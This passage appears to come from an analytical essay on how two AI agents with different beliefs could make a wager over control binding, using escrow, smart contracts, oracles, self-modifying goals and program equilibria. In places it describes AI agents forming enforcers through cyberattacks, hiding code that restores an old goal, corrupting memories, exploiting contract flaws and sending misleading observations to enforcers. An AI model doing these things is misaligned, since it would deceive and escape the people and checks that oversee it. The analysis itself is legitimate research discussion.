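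In 1870 the escrow holder paid the winner over the loser's objections, but the law then undid the transfer. A and B would therefore need terms that prevent a depositor from withdrawing its permission once the test has begun, and their holder should settle as soon as it knows the result. These terms would not have stopped Hampden's campaign, because he used resources that were never part of the stake. A losing agent could likewise use any resources it had not staked to fight a settlement after it had taken place.

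### Why courts refused to enforce bets

English common law originally enforced wagers on lawful subjects, according to the Queen's Bench Division, though judges sometimes declined to hear cases about low or frivolous wagers because they thought them unworthy of a court's time. Parliament then banned various forms of betting, and the Act of 1845 ended the distinction between one wager and another. One judge had said that the Act was meant to keep betting disputes out of court altogether and that a bet "ought to be a contract of honor".

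Refusing to enforce bets also discourages people from making them, as Schelling points out. But it gives power to anyone who can enforce agreements by other means. During Prohibition in the United States, the law would not protect liquor labels, so only the bigger gangs could guarantee the quality of what they sold, which helped them build monopolies.

According to OUPblog, courts in the late 1700s enforced wagers on horse races and presidential elections but refused to enforce stock sales they thought too risky. By the mid-1800s they had reversed both positions. The legal scholar Lynn Stout (2012) gives an economic reason to be suspicious of speculation, arguing that when traders speculate because each is optimistic about a different outcome, their trading predictably causes losses to society.

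Her argument applies to only some wagers over control. If A and B bet on the weather in a distant town, each expects 82 lives, but an onlooker with no opinion about either the weather or the two theories expects only 50, the same as for a coin flip. If they bet on the 80% test, the onlooker expects 80, as they do. A court that wanted to enforce only useful wagers could ask whether the result is evidence about how the winner should use the stake.

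*Part 17 Legality and Enforceability of Gambling Contracts* of the *Gambling Act 2005* repealed the provision that Hampden had relied on. Since September 2007, a contract in Britain is no longer unenforceable just because it relates to gambling. But the judges in *Hampden v. Walsh* added that they would probably have reached the same decision if the agreement had not been a wager, because Walsh was still Hampden's agent. The terms on which a holder takes the stake may therefore matter even where bets are enforceable.

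### When the stake is control

Contracts can transfer control as well as money. Aghion and Bolton (1992) modelled an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money and cannot write a contract that settles every later decision. In their model, the two may do best if the entrepreneur runs the firm after a good result and the investor takes over after a bad one. Kaplan and Strömberg (2003) studied real venture capital contracts and found that investors often gained full control if the company did poorly, while founders kept more control if it did well. A founder who loses control this way may still believe, perhaps correctly, that the investor is wrong. The founder usually gives way because a court with authority over both of them can order the transfer.

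According to the political Coase theorem, people who can bargain without obstacles will agree on efficient policies, whoever starts out in charge. For example, if a ruler's policy harmed others more than it benefited him, they could pay him to give it up. Acemoglu explains in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that such bargains fail because the ruler can take the payment and keep the policy, and no outside agency is strong enough to hold him to the deal. A and B face the same problem if they are the most powerful agents around, or if the winner of their wager would become the most powerful.

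*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment by Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, gives some evidence that groups do better when players have more ways to bind themselves. This held even when only some players could make binding commitments, and even when the group first had to redistribute power to make use of them. The experimenters could guarantee that commitments held, so the results show the value of having an enforcer but not where A and B might find one.

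AI agents might create their own enforcers. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein imagines AI systems pooling money through digital banking and punishing uncooperative members with cyberattacks. Later they might pay for police forces to protect them from rogue agents, and then impose taxes. He describes these as steps by which AI systems could become strong enough to fight human states, so such an enforcer would carry dangers far beyond a dispute between two agents. It would also have to be able to overpower A or B. It would then hold the highest power itself, and A and B would need to know what would make it keep its word.

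The escrow holder may not have to overpower anyone if A and B wager the resources they would otherwise fight with. Once these are in escrow, the loser has few resources left to fight for them. A complies once its chance of winning a fight falls to about one in five, so the loser does not have to be completely helpless.

A and B would have to put their resources into escrow without leaving either exposed, since B could attack if A handed over its resources first. They could alternate small instalments, as Schelling suggests for exchanges of this kind. Instalments work better at this stage than at settlement, because before the test both agents still want to complete the exchange.

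A and B could also avoid giving any single holder full control. Schelling mentions partners who tear a treasure map in half, or who let one carry the gun and the other the ammunition. Firms that require several signatures on a cheque do the same. Suppose the stake is a set of computers that obey only instructions signed with two of three secret keys, and A, B and an arbiter each hold one key. After the test, the arbiter signs with the winner. The arbiter cannot use the computers alone, so it does not need to be stronger than A or B, and a program could take over part of its job. This works less well for a factory or land, which A could occupy.

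### An arbiter with beliefs of its own

The arbiter could also sign with the loser, A. An arbiter with no interest in saving lives would have no opinion about the plans, but A might bribe it. An arbiter with the same goal as A and B would want nothing for itself, so a personal bribe would not tempt it. But its own beliefs about the two theories might lead it to agree with A that handing the stake to B would be a mistake.

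An adjudicator who shares the loser's beliefs can misread the evidence, as Carpenter did. He was a printer who had written a book defending the flat earth, and Hampden chose him for that reason or at least knew of it. Carpenter does not seem to have been dishonest, since he signed accurate sketches and was delighted by evidence he had misunderstood. Wallace had also chosen a partisan, Coulcher, and the wager stalled until both sides turned to Walsh.

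A and B can work out which arbiters would follow their test willingly. Like Critch and Russell's machine with equal weights, an arbiter that begins with even odds between the theories ends up 80% confident in the one the result favours. It then gives the stake to the winner because it thinks this is best, so it doesn't have to keep a promise it regrets. Any arbiter that starts between 20% and 80% confident in A's theory would also follow the result willingly. An arbiter outside that range would prefer the same plan whatever the test showed. A test that was right 95% of the time would widen the range to between 5% and 95%.

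So the agents need an arbiter that is undecided and holds a key. It doesn't have to be stronger than they are or put its word above the shared goal. But it is hard to find out what an arbiter believes. Each agent would prefer one that secretly agreed with it, so each will suspect the arbiters that the other proposes. An arbiter that wants A's plan to go ahead also has a reason to pretend to be undecided.

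An undecided arbiter can also change its mind. After B's win, A would have to produce evidence at least four times as likely under A's theory as under B's to bring the arbiter back to even odds. A has reason to try, and the arbiter has reason to listen because they share a goal. Walsh heard Carpenter's case in this way and did not change his mind, but the delay gave Hampden time to demand his money.

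More arbiters would make each one's opinion less important. Suppose five arbiters share the deciding key, any three of them can use it, and each has a 20% chance of siding with the loser. If their judgements are independent, at least three will side with the loser only about 6% of the time. But AI arbiters trained on similar data might well make the same mistakes, in which case five would be little better than one. A and B might find it easier to trust an arbiter they had built together, because they could set its prior to even odds themselves.

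## Can a smart contract carry out the transfer?

Every escrow holder considered so far could change its mind. A smart contract is a program that holds assets and transfers them once set conditions are met, even if someone objects. It runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many separate computers keep and update together under common rules. The assets are usually tokens, which are units that the ledger assigns to owners.

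Suppose A and B stake tokens. They write a contract that fixes the test, the deadline and the oracle (the source that will report the result), and both read the code before committing anything. They then sign a single transaction that moves both deposits into the contract, or neither if one agent's tokens are missing, so nobody has to go first. After the test, the oracle posts the result on the ledger. Anyone can then trigger the settlement, and the contract sends the whole stake to the winner without the loser's signature.

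A smart contract prevents the loser from withholding the locked assets or taking them back. Hampden could reclaim his £500 because Walsh held it only with Hampden's permission, but a contract with no withdrawal instruction doesn't need the depositor's continuing permission to hold the assets. The loser can still dispute the result, attack the ledger or the code, and fight using anything it did not lock up.

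A and B also have to decide what happens if no result arrives. If the contract returns the deposits after the deadline, A gains by blocking the report, because a refund would let it fight for 40 expected lives instead of settling for 31. If the contract holds them until a report arrives, a broken oracle could lock them up permanently. A backup oracle would help if A could not block it too.

Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on real events, runs on such contracts. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, traces 185,550 of its questions through the process. He distinguishes resolution, which selects the accepted outcome, from settlement, which makes the payout enforceable against the locked money. In the standard code, one transaction fetches the oracle's final answer and records the payout, so the loser has no time to object between the two steps, as Hampden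 did after Walsh's letter.

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues argue in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) that research on cooperation between AI agents often assumes a trusted mediator or another way to make commitments credible, without asking how it would withstand an attack. They recommend studying blockchains because trading programs already use them against determined opponents, with millions to billions of dollars at stake. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues expect software-based commitments to be more useful to agents in the short term than legal contracts or public promises. One agent can already write a smart contract and another can check it, just as two people could. They think the main limit is the kind of transaction a blockchain can carry out.

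### What the contract can reach

Chan and colleagues give the example of a contract about a building, which may depend on the building's physical condition. A smart contract cannot be used without a reliable digital connection to that fact. The same difficulty arises when the asset to be transferred after a wager is outside the ledger.

| Stake | What the contract can do | What the loser can still do |
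|---|---|---|
| Tokens native to the ledger | Transfer them | Try to have the ledger changed |
| Tokens that stand for dollars | Transfer them | Ask the issuing company to freeze them |
| Time on rented computers | Record the winner as the authorised user | Persuade the operator to ignore the record |
| Machines on the loser's premises | Record the winner as the owner | Keep using them |
| Passwords, software and know-how | Release a copy | Keep its own copy |

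If A hands over the secret key that controls a computer, A may have kept a copy. It is safer to program the computer to accept only instructions signed with the key of whichever agent the ledger lists as its user. But someone with physical access to the computer could change the program. Staff are even harder to transfer because they can refuse to work for B.

The contract can work while holding only part of each agent's resources. Suppose A and B begin with equal resources, and each one's chance of winning a fight equals its share of their combined resources at the time. After losing the 80% test, A stops wanting to fight once its chance falls to one in five, so B must end up with four fifths of the total. For that, the contract must hold at least 60% of what each agent began with. This might be feasible for trading agents whose strength is mostly money, but not for agents that would fight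 with factories or weapons.

Tokens can also back a promise about assets off the ledger. A and B could each lock up a deposit, which the contract destroys if the oracle reports that the loser has kept the machines. Sun and colleagues say such devices generally work this way, with an agent committing to destroy more than it could gain by deviating. A human escrow holder might relent, since by then both agents would rather save the deposit, but a contract can be written without that option. A and B would then both want the oracle to report falsely that the loser had complied, so the threat is credible only if they cannot persuade the oracle to do so.

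### Who reports the result

Polymarket relies on an oracle called UMA, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it. The proposer typically posts a $750 bond, and a challenger posts the same amount. The challenge window lasts between two hours and two days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). On Polymarket, a first challenge restarts the process with a new proposal. A second challenge can send the question to holders of UMA's token, who vote over 48 to 96 hours with one vote for each token they have staked. Voters in the minority pay a penalty.

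A losing agent could therefore buy several days' delay for the price of two bonds, a trivial sum in a wager over large resources. Few traders do this. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found disputes in 2,358 markets, less than 1% of those settled through UMA. Many disputes are also routine. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended in a decision that the proposed answer had come too early. These figures are only mildly reassuring for A and B, because the losers of most bets don't believe that lives depend on overturning the result.

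A 2026 dispute shows how much can depend on the wording of a question. Polymarket asked whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* reports a trading volume of more than $60 million. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May, but disclosed the sale only on 1 June. One side argued that the date of the sale decided the matter, and the other argued that nobody had confirmed a sale before the deadline.

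Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that someone proposed "No" before traders noticed the filing. That proposal was challenged, as was a second "No", and the question went to a vote. Polymarket meanwhile added a note to the market ruling out confirmation that arrived after the deadline. "No" prevailed, and Liu and colleagues cite a July report that traders were suing Polymarket over the ruling. The losers could sue but could not withhold the money, which is the protection A and B want from a contract. A and B would still need to state beforehand whether a result counts from when it occurs or from when someone confirms it.

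They would also have to decide who may interpret the terms once the stake is locked. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications that Polymarket question creators added to the rules of their questions. Administrators of the contracts that connect Polymarket to the oracle can also pause or reset a question, or resolve it manually after a safety period. He notes that the existence of these powers does not show how often anyone uses them. If A could influence the administrators, it could affect the resolution without influencing the voters.

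The voters may have a financial stake in the disputes they settle. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over the previous year, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest wallets held more than half the votes in most disputes. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and blamed the complaints on traders who had lost. One voter who bet on disputes he was judging argued that voters without a stake spend five minutes at most on research. He may be right about that, but a voter who stands to gain from one answer has less reason to look for evidence against it.

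The penalty for voting with the minority does not remove the problem, because voters can avoid the penalty by matching the majority. If they expect the largest holders to support a false answer, they have a reason to support it too. Liu and colleagues describe a $7 million market in March 2025 on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. There was no qualifying agreement, but someone proposed "Yes", and the voters upheld it after a challenge. According to Crypto Valley Journal, a single participant used a quarter of the voting power.

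### What a false report is worth to the loser

Suppose the people who run A and B's oracle will sell their report to the highest bidder, and the bribe saves no lives. If lives saved are proportional to resources, A would pay up to 56% of the stake for a false report, because it estimates that the remaining 44% would save as many lives on its own plan as the whole stake would on B's. B would pay even more for a true report, since it is now 97% confident in its theory. B therefore wins the bidding, but has to spend more than half the stake. Before the test, a wager with such an oracle is worth about 36 lives (0.8 × 44.4), less than the 40 each agent expects from a fight.

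Bribes may also be hard to detect. Sun and colleagues imagine two cars that share a crossing by following a mediator's random signals. A driver who follows the signals has an average payoff of 4.3, but one who bribes the mediator to send the most favourable signal every time gets 7. The other driver cannot prove bribery from a run of bad luck, because honest signals could have produced it. A and B's test has the same weakness, because even when run honestly it goes against the true theory one time in five. A and B should therefore record the raw measurements so that others can check the report against them.

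Liu and colleagues propose a rule to make manipulation unprofitable. The tokens that voters put at risk must be worth at least the possible gain from a false result, divided by the share of the vote needed to control the outcome. UMA's threshold is 65%, so a possible gain of $1 million requires about $1.54 million in tokens at risk. An attacker would then have to risk at least $1 million to gain $1 million. In 24 of the 3,029 disputed markets they studied, even all the tokens available for voting were together worth too little to satisfy the rule.

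The rule works only if dishonest voters lose their tokens. Under UMA's current system, the winning vote defines the right answer, so a majority that votes falsely faces no direct penalty. Liu and colleagues add a second reviewer who can confiscate the tokens behind a false vote and use them to compensate those harmed, though the original payout stands. If A controlled the vote and B received the compensation, A would be deterred only if the confiscated tokens were worth as much as the whole stake, which is the amount the rule requires. But their proof assumes that someone appeals every manipulated result and that the reviewer judges correctly. A and B would still need a reviewer they trusted, although they would seldom have to use it.

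A loser could also falsify the information an oracle relies on. Protos describes a market on whether the Department of Government Efficiency, a US cost-cutting body, would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts. The rules named a tracking website as the source. The website showed more than $3 billion, but according to Protos the figure rested on false claims from the department itself, so an honest oracle that followed the rules would have reported a falsehood. Sun and colleagues say that AI agents may similarly learn to send misleading observations to whatever device enforces their agreements.

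If the test is itself a computation, A and B may not need an outside reporter. They could seal a set of data, have two programs forecast it, and give control to the agent whose program does better. Cryptographers have developed short proofs that a program ran correctly, which a contract can check without rerunning the program. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that such proofs were feasible for neural networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, at 10 to 20 times the normal running time. They noted that most methods in use instead watched for cheating and punished it afterwards, which works poorly when a single act of cheating can bring an enormous gain. A wager over control offers such a gain. A proof would remove the need to punish a false calculation, but A and B would still have to check that the data were genuine.

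### When participants rewrite the ledger

A contract's result lasts only as long as the people who run the ledger accept it. In 2016 investors put about $150 million worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into The DAO, an investment fund that ran on a smart contract. In June someone exploited a flaw in the code to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The code blocked withdrawal of the money for several weeks, and developers used the time to write a new version of Ethereum's own software. Most participants adopted the new version on 20 July, and it moved the ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it.

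Opponents argued that the code was the agreement and that nobody should change its results afterwards. Some of them kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, without the reversal.

Such reversals are rare. In 2017 a fault froze about half a million ether in wallets made by the company Parity, and Ethereum's participants did not agree to release it. They would probably not reverse an ordinary bet between two AI agents either. But the larger the stake, the more reason outsiders have to intervene, and A could tell them sincerely that B's plan would probably lead to deaths. If the participants then split over whether to reverse the transfer, one version of the ledger might assign the stake to B while the other returned A's share. Any tokens at stake would then have uncertain value, and the operators of any computers programmed to obey the ledger would have to choose which version to follow.

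An agent might also interfere with the ledger without changing its rules. Sun and colleagues explain that whoever assembles the next block of transactions can see other users' instructions, choose their order and insert its own. An agent might instead flood the network to block others' messages. A could keep the oracle's report off the ledger in these ways until the deadline passed, which is another reason not to make a refund the default. A and B would be safer on a ledger that neither has much power over, but two agents that together controlled most of the world's computing power might not find one.

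Some ability to reverse a transfer could still be useful. Chan and colleagues suggest that two parties might agree to undo a transaction if an independent monitor found that one agent had hijacked the other. A would want this protection if it suspected B of tampering with the test. But whoever can undo a fraudulent transfer may also be able to undo an honest one, so A would have a reason to allege fraud whenever it lost.

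### Flaws in the code

The DAO's investors lost control of their money because the program allowed something they had not intended. An agent that found a similar flaw in the wager's contract could keep quiet about it, collect the stake if it won, and use the flaw to take the stake if it lost. A would then expect 90 lives from the wager instead of 80.

Both agents have reason to look for flaws in the contract before locking up their tokens, but the more capable one is more likely to find them. Chan and colleagues noted in 2025 that language models could already help to find vulnerabilities in real-world code, and models have improved greatly since then. A and B can use these models to check their contract, but code that looked safe when they signed it may not be safe against a newer model by the time the test ends, and this risk grows with the length of the wager.

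Six firms audited the code for Polymarket's new contracts, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). One firm also formally verified the code by proving mathematically that it meets a written specification. Polymarket offers up to $5 million to anyone who reports a critical flaw. But even a correct proof covers only what the specification mentions, and a $5 million reward would not tempt an agent that could use a flaw to take a much larger stake.

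A and B could keep their contract short, since it has to do little more than hold tokens and send them to one of two addresses. They could give someone the power to pause or repair it, but that person could then block the settlement. Leaving out this power is probably safer if the program is short and both agents have checked it.

### Stakes that a contract can secure now

A smart contract can currently secure a modest stake of tokens if neither agent controls the ledger and the test has a result that is either clear and public or provable by computation. Two agents could use one to decide which of them will manage a shared trading fund. They could also stake prepaid computing time if the seller had agreed to serve whichever agent the ledger lists. Chan and colleagues add that consumers' lack of trust in blockchains after several high-profile scandals could hinder wider adoption.

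The value of the oracle's tokens limits how large a stake it can safely decide. In 2025 traders exchanged $242 million in a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the UMA tokens in circulation were then worth $95 million. Trading volume counts the same money each time it changes hands, so less than $242 million was at stake. At those prices, 65% of the tokens would have cost about $62 million, and control of a vote could have cost less because many holders do not vote. A and B should not let such a vote decide a stake worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

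Control over most of an economy, or over an army, is far beyond these limits. A smart contract also can't transfer the loser's own abilities, because A would keep its skills and plans after every token had moved to B. To bind those, A would have to change itself before the test.

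## Can an agent rewrite or replace itself so that it will comply?

A smart contract can transfer tokens, but it leaves the loser just as tempted to renege. Before the test, though, A would like to become an agent that complies after losing, provided that B does too, because each then expects 80 lives from the wager instead of 40. An AI agent might be able to make this change by adding compliance to its goal, switching to a decision rule that holds it to the policy it chose before the test, or adopting the winner's beliefs. The two agents could also hand all their resources to a joint successor and shut themselves down.

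### Adding compliance to the goal

Agents normally have reason to protect their goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. It would judge the switch by how many paperclips would result, and so reject it. Even if behaving differently would produce more paperclips, the AI could usually change its behaviour without changing its goal.

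The exception arises when other agents can see the goal and respond to it. Suppose an AI promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has, the AI gains nothing by paying, so she does not believe the promise. If the AI visibly changes its goal so that it hates breaking its word, Alice treats it well, and the AI does better even by its old goal. Miller and colleagues name three conditions for such a change: the agent expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goal. A meets the first two, and the third depends on what B can check.

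After losing the 80% test, A expects fighting to save about nine more lives than complying, so it would comply if it considered breaking the wager as bad as ten deaths. Later evidence could make fighting more attractive, but A values a fight at 40 lives whatever it believes about the theories. A penalty worth slightly more than 40 lives would therefore hold even if A became certain that B was wrong. If A could keep control without a fight, the penalty would have to be worth more than 100 lives. Unlike a forfeited deposit, this penalty destroys nothing, because it exists only in how A ranks outcomes.

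Before the test, A judges that it is giving up little in return for B's compliance. But it no longer has exactly the shared goal, since it would now let people die rather than break the wager.

The new value also has to cover every way of obstructing the settlement. If A objects only to defying a result, it could still sabotage the test when the early data go against it, or leave instructions for another agent to fight on its behalf.

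Once A has changed its goal, it doesn't want to change it back, because doing so to fight would be wrong by the new goal. But Miller and colleagues point out that, before the change, an agent could hide a virus near its own code that later restores the old goal against the changed agent's will. The changed agent would search for such a virus, but its earlier self might have corrupted its memories to conceal it.

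A series of open changes can also leave an agent with a goal it never wanted. In another of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser each agree to value both products equally. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Giving in is worthwhile by their current goal because of the extra thumbtacks. The paperclip maximiser has now made two voluntary changes and ended up opposed to paperclips. It could have protected itself by refusing any later change that was bad by its original goal, but a partner would trust it less if its original goal still had that much influence. B would similarly want A's new value to rule out any change that would weaken that value before settlement.

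An agent that can rewrite its goal may also find it harder to rely on its reputation. If it breaks a promise, it can win back trust by changing itself again, so it has less to lose. If it refused to make a change that others could verify, they would wonder why and trust it less.

### Changing the decision rule or the beliefs

A could keep its goal and become updateless, so that it follows the policy that looked best before it learned the result. It would not have to decide how heavily to penalize reneging, and the same rule would cover future agreements. But the rule would also affect every later decision, including those where A had chosen its policy badly.

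The rule could still fail after a loss if A's policy was to comply only with agents that would have complied too, because A could decide that B would have cheated. A could prevent this by complying unconditionally. That would reduce the expected lives only from 40 to 37.6 if B turned out to be a cheat, but unconditional compliance would give B no reason to become trustworthy.

Adopting the winner's beliefs goes further, because the loser then wants the winner's plan to succeed. If the loser's help would again save ten more lives when the winner's plan is right, a converted loser would willingly help. Since the winner is right 80% of the time, this adds eight lives to the value of the wager, raising it from 80 to 88.

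But nobody is left to argue for the losing plan. Suppose B wins, A adopts B's beliefs, and a second test of the same quality then favours A's original theory. The two results cancel out, so an onlooker who started at even odds would be undecided again, but A and B would both be 90% confident in B's theory and would carry on with B's plan. Other agents might also count A and B as two independent sources, even though A copied its beliefs from B.

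The conversion could also wear off. If A changes only its final probability and keeps the evidence and habits of reasoning that produced its old opinion, it may arrive at that opinion again. To prevent this, A would have to replace much of what it knows about the subject.

The agents would do better if both adopted the average of their priors before the test. They would then follow the result willingly, and a contrary second result would make both undecided again, as it should. But if A alone made this change, B would still fight after losing, and A's expectation would fall to 37.6 lives. The same problem arises with a new goal or decision rule, so each agent wants to change only if the other does.

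### Programs that read each other

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how two players can make such conditional commitments. Each player submits a program to act for it. A program is a file as well as a set of instructions, so each player's program can read the other's and compare the two. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by changing only its own program.

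A and B could each submit this program for their wager:

```
Read the other agent's program.
If it is identical to this one:
    run the test
    give control to the agent whose theory the result favours
Otherwise:
    fight for control
```

If both agents submit this program, each expects 80 lives. If A submits anything else, even a program that differs only in what it does after a loss, B's program fights and A can expect no more than 40. The same holds for B, so neither agent benefits from switching. Each program must have final control over its agent's resources, because an agent that could overrule its program after losing would not be bound by it.

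Two programs that always fight are also in equilibrium, because neither agent gains by being the only one to stop. Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs can sustain any achievable set of payoffs in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to hold it down (restated in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). This includes lopsided wagers, such as one that gives control to B only after two results in its favour. A and B can make an agreement hold by reading each other's code, but they still have to bargain over which agreement to make.

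Exact matching breaks easily, because a different variable name or an extra comment can make two otherwise identical programs fight. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two programs that use exact matching and defect against each other because one is written in C++ and the other in Python. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A program could carry a list of other programs to accept, but somebody would have to choose them in advance.

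This is less of a problem for two agents that can talk beforehand, because they can agree on a single text. But A and B have different beliefs, so they cannot be completely identical. At most, they can share the part that carries out the settlement, and each must then make sure that nothing in the rest of the other agent can bypass it.

### Proofs and simulations

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does instead of how its author wrote it. Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic that applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic. If the system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then it can prove the statement.

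If the statement that both FairBots cooperate had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, making the statement true. The proof system can prove this from the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

FairBots can do this even if they are written in different programming languages, and nobody can exploit them as long as the formal system proves only true statements. The original version searches through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do, but the 2016 paper showed that a version with limited resources also works. A and B could use the same method by replacing "cooperate" with "hand over control after losing".

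An agent that complies unless it finds proof of bad faith would lose out to one that refuses unless it finds proof of good faith. This follows from a computer-checked proof by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, about two programs that play each other. The first defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and the second cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so they must act in opposite ways. The first program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

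Proofs are hard to find for complicated programs, and Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. A program can instead simulate its opponent, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and they never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. If that probability is 5%, two such programs go through 19 nested simulations on average before one stops. In the running example, an agent that 5% of the time complied without simulating its opponent would lose only about 0.12 lives on average to an opponent that always fought.

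With three or more players, each simulation can start several others, and the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop. They also prove that simulation without shared random numbers cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's matching programs can.

Simulation could even influence an agent that had made no commitment. Suppose B runs a copy of A, shows it a made-up loss, and will honour the wager only if the copy complies. When A sees itself lose, it may be the copy. If it is, complying raises the value of the wager from 40 lives to 80. If it is the real A, complying loses about nine lives. A should comply if it thinks there is more than about a 19% chance that it is the copy. But if A can tell a simulation from a real loss, it will comply in every simulation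 and fight when it actually loses.

### Language models as readers

Until recently, few programs could make much sense of another program's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 where programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random. Language models can now read such code, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program.

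In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models read code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a random string. If B could recognise A's policy 88% of the time, complying would be worth about 75 lives to A, and planning to fight would be worth about 45.

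But those 239 strategies were not meant to hide anything. In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote new programs over ten rounds and could see their opponent's previous program. Only the agents instructed to deceive wrote misleading code with any frequency, and they did not do much better than their opponents. The programs also relied less on reading each other's code after the first round, as the agents learned from how earlier rounds had gone. A one-off wager has no earlier rounds to learn from. The experiments also assumed that every agent saw the other's true code.

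Glass has players publish their strategies in plain English instead of code. One player at a time can share a sum equally or take it all, and a language model reads both players' strategies and decides what that player's strategy requires. Among the nine strategies tested, the winner shared with exactly those players that would share with it, and the one that always took everything came last. Two other models judged the same 81 pairings and agreed with the first on 79 and 78 of them.

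When two strategies each promise to share if the other would, both sharing and both taking are consistent with the documents. The model acting as judge chose sharing. Glass attributes this to the judge and not to the strategies, so another judge could choose differently. Misreadings also replace failed proofs as the source of error, and being misread hurts a strategy about five times as much as misreading someone else. A and B might use such a judge to check whether their published policies are compatible. But the judge in this game also carries out the decision, so the players cannot depart from their documents. The results therefore give no evidence about whether A would follow its own document after losing.

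### Building a joint successor

A and B could avoid having a loser by merging their goals. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, revisits an idea he had proposed on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Two AIs could build a third whose goal was a weighted sum of theirs, then give it all their assets. Tim Freeman, another list member, suggested how an agent could show what code it would run in future. Both parties would watch its replacement being built and check that the replacement ran the agreed code. The original would then hand over its resources and shut down. Some writers call such a merger of goals a "value handshake".

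A and B already have the same goal, so they only need to combine their beliefs. They could build a successor that starts with even odds between the theories, give it everything, and let it run the test and carry out the plan that the result favours. Before the test, each agent expects 80 lives from this, the same as from a wager with a compliant loser. The handover happens before either agent has lost, while both still want it.

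The agents give up their separate existence, which neither values for its own sake. They also give up the chance to correct a mistake in the successor's design. If a faulty successor would save nobody, building a successor is better than fighting as long as it has more than a 50% chance of working as intended. If a faulty successor would do harm, that chance would have to be higher. The stronger engineer might also hide something in the design that the other could not find.

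Dai noticed a further difficulty with mergers. Suppose two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Each can try one combination for $1, and the dollar would otherwise bring it 2 units of value. The contents are worth 3 units. Each AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 2.7 units (0.9 × 3). A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% probability. Each guess would then be worth only 1.35 units, less than the 2 units the dollar would otherwise bring, so the merged AI would try neither. Both original AIs foresee this and refuse to merge.

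This assumes that each AI wants the contents for itself. Suppose instead that they share a goal, so both value the contents at 3 units and each saved dollar at 2, whoever has them. If they stay separate, each still tries its guess, but now also regrets the other's dollar, which it considers wasted on a hopeless combination. The table shows what each AI expects by its own beliefs.

| Arrangement | Each AI counts only its own gains | The AIs share a goal |
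|---|---|---|
| Stay separate, and each tries its guess | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Merge with averaged beliefs, and try neither | 2 | 4 |

When the two AIs share a goal, both prefer the merger. Each would like it even more if they tried only its own guess, which it values at 4.7, but the other would object.

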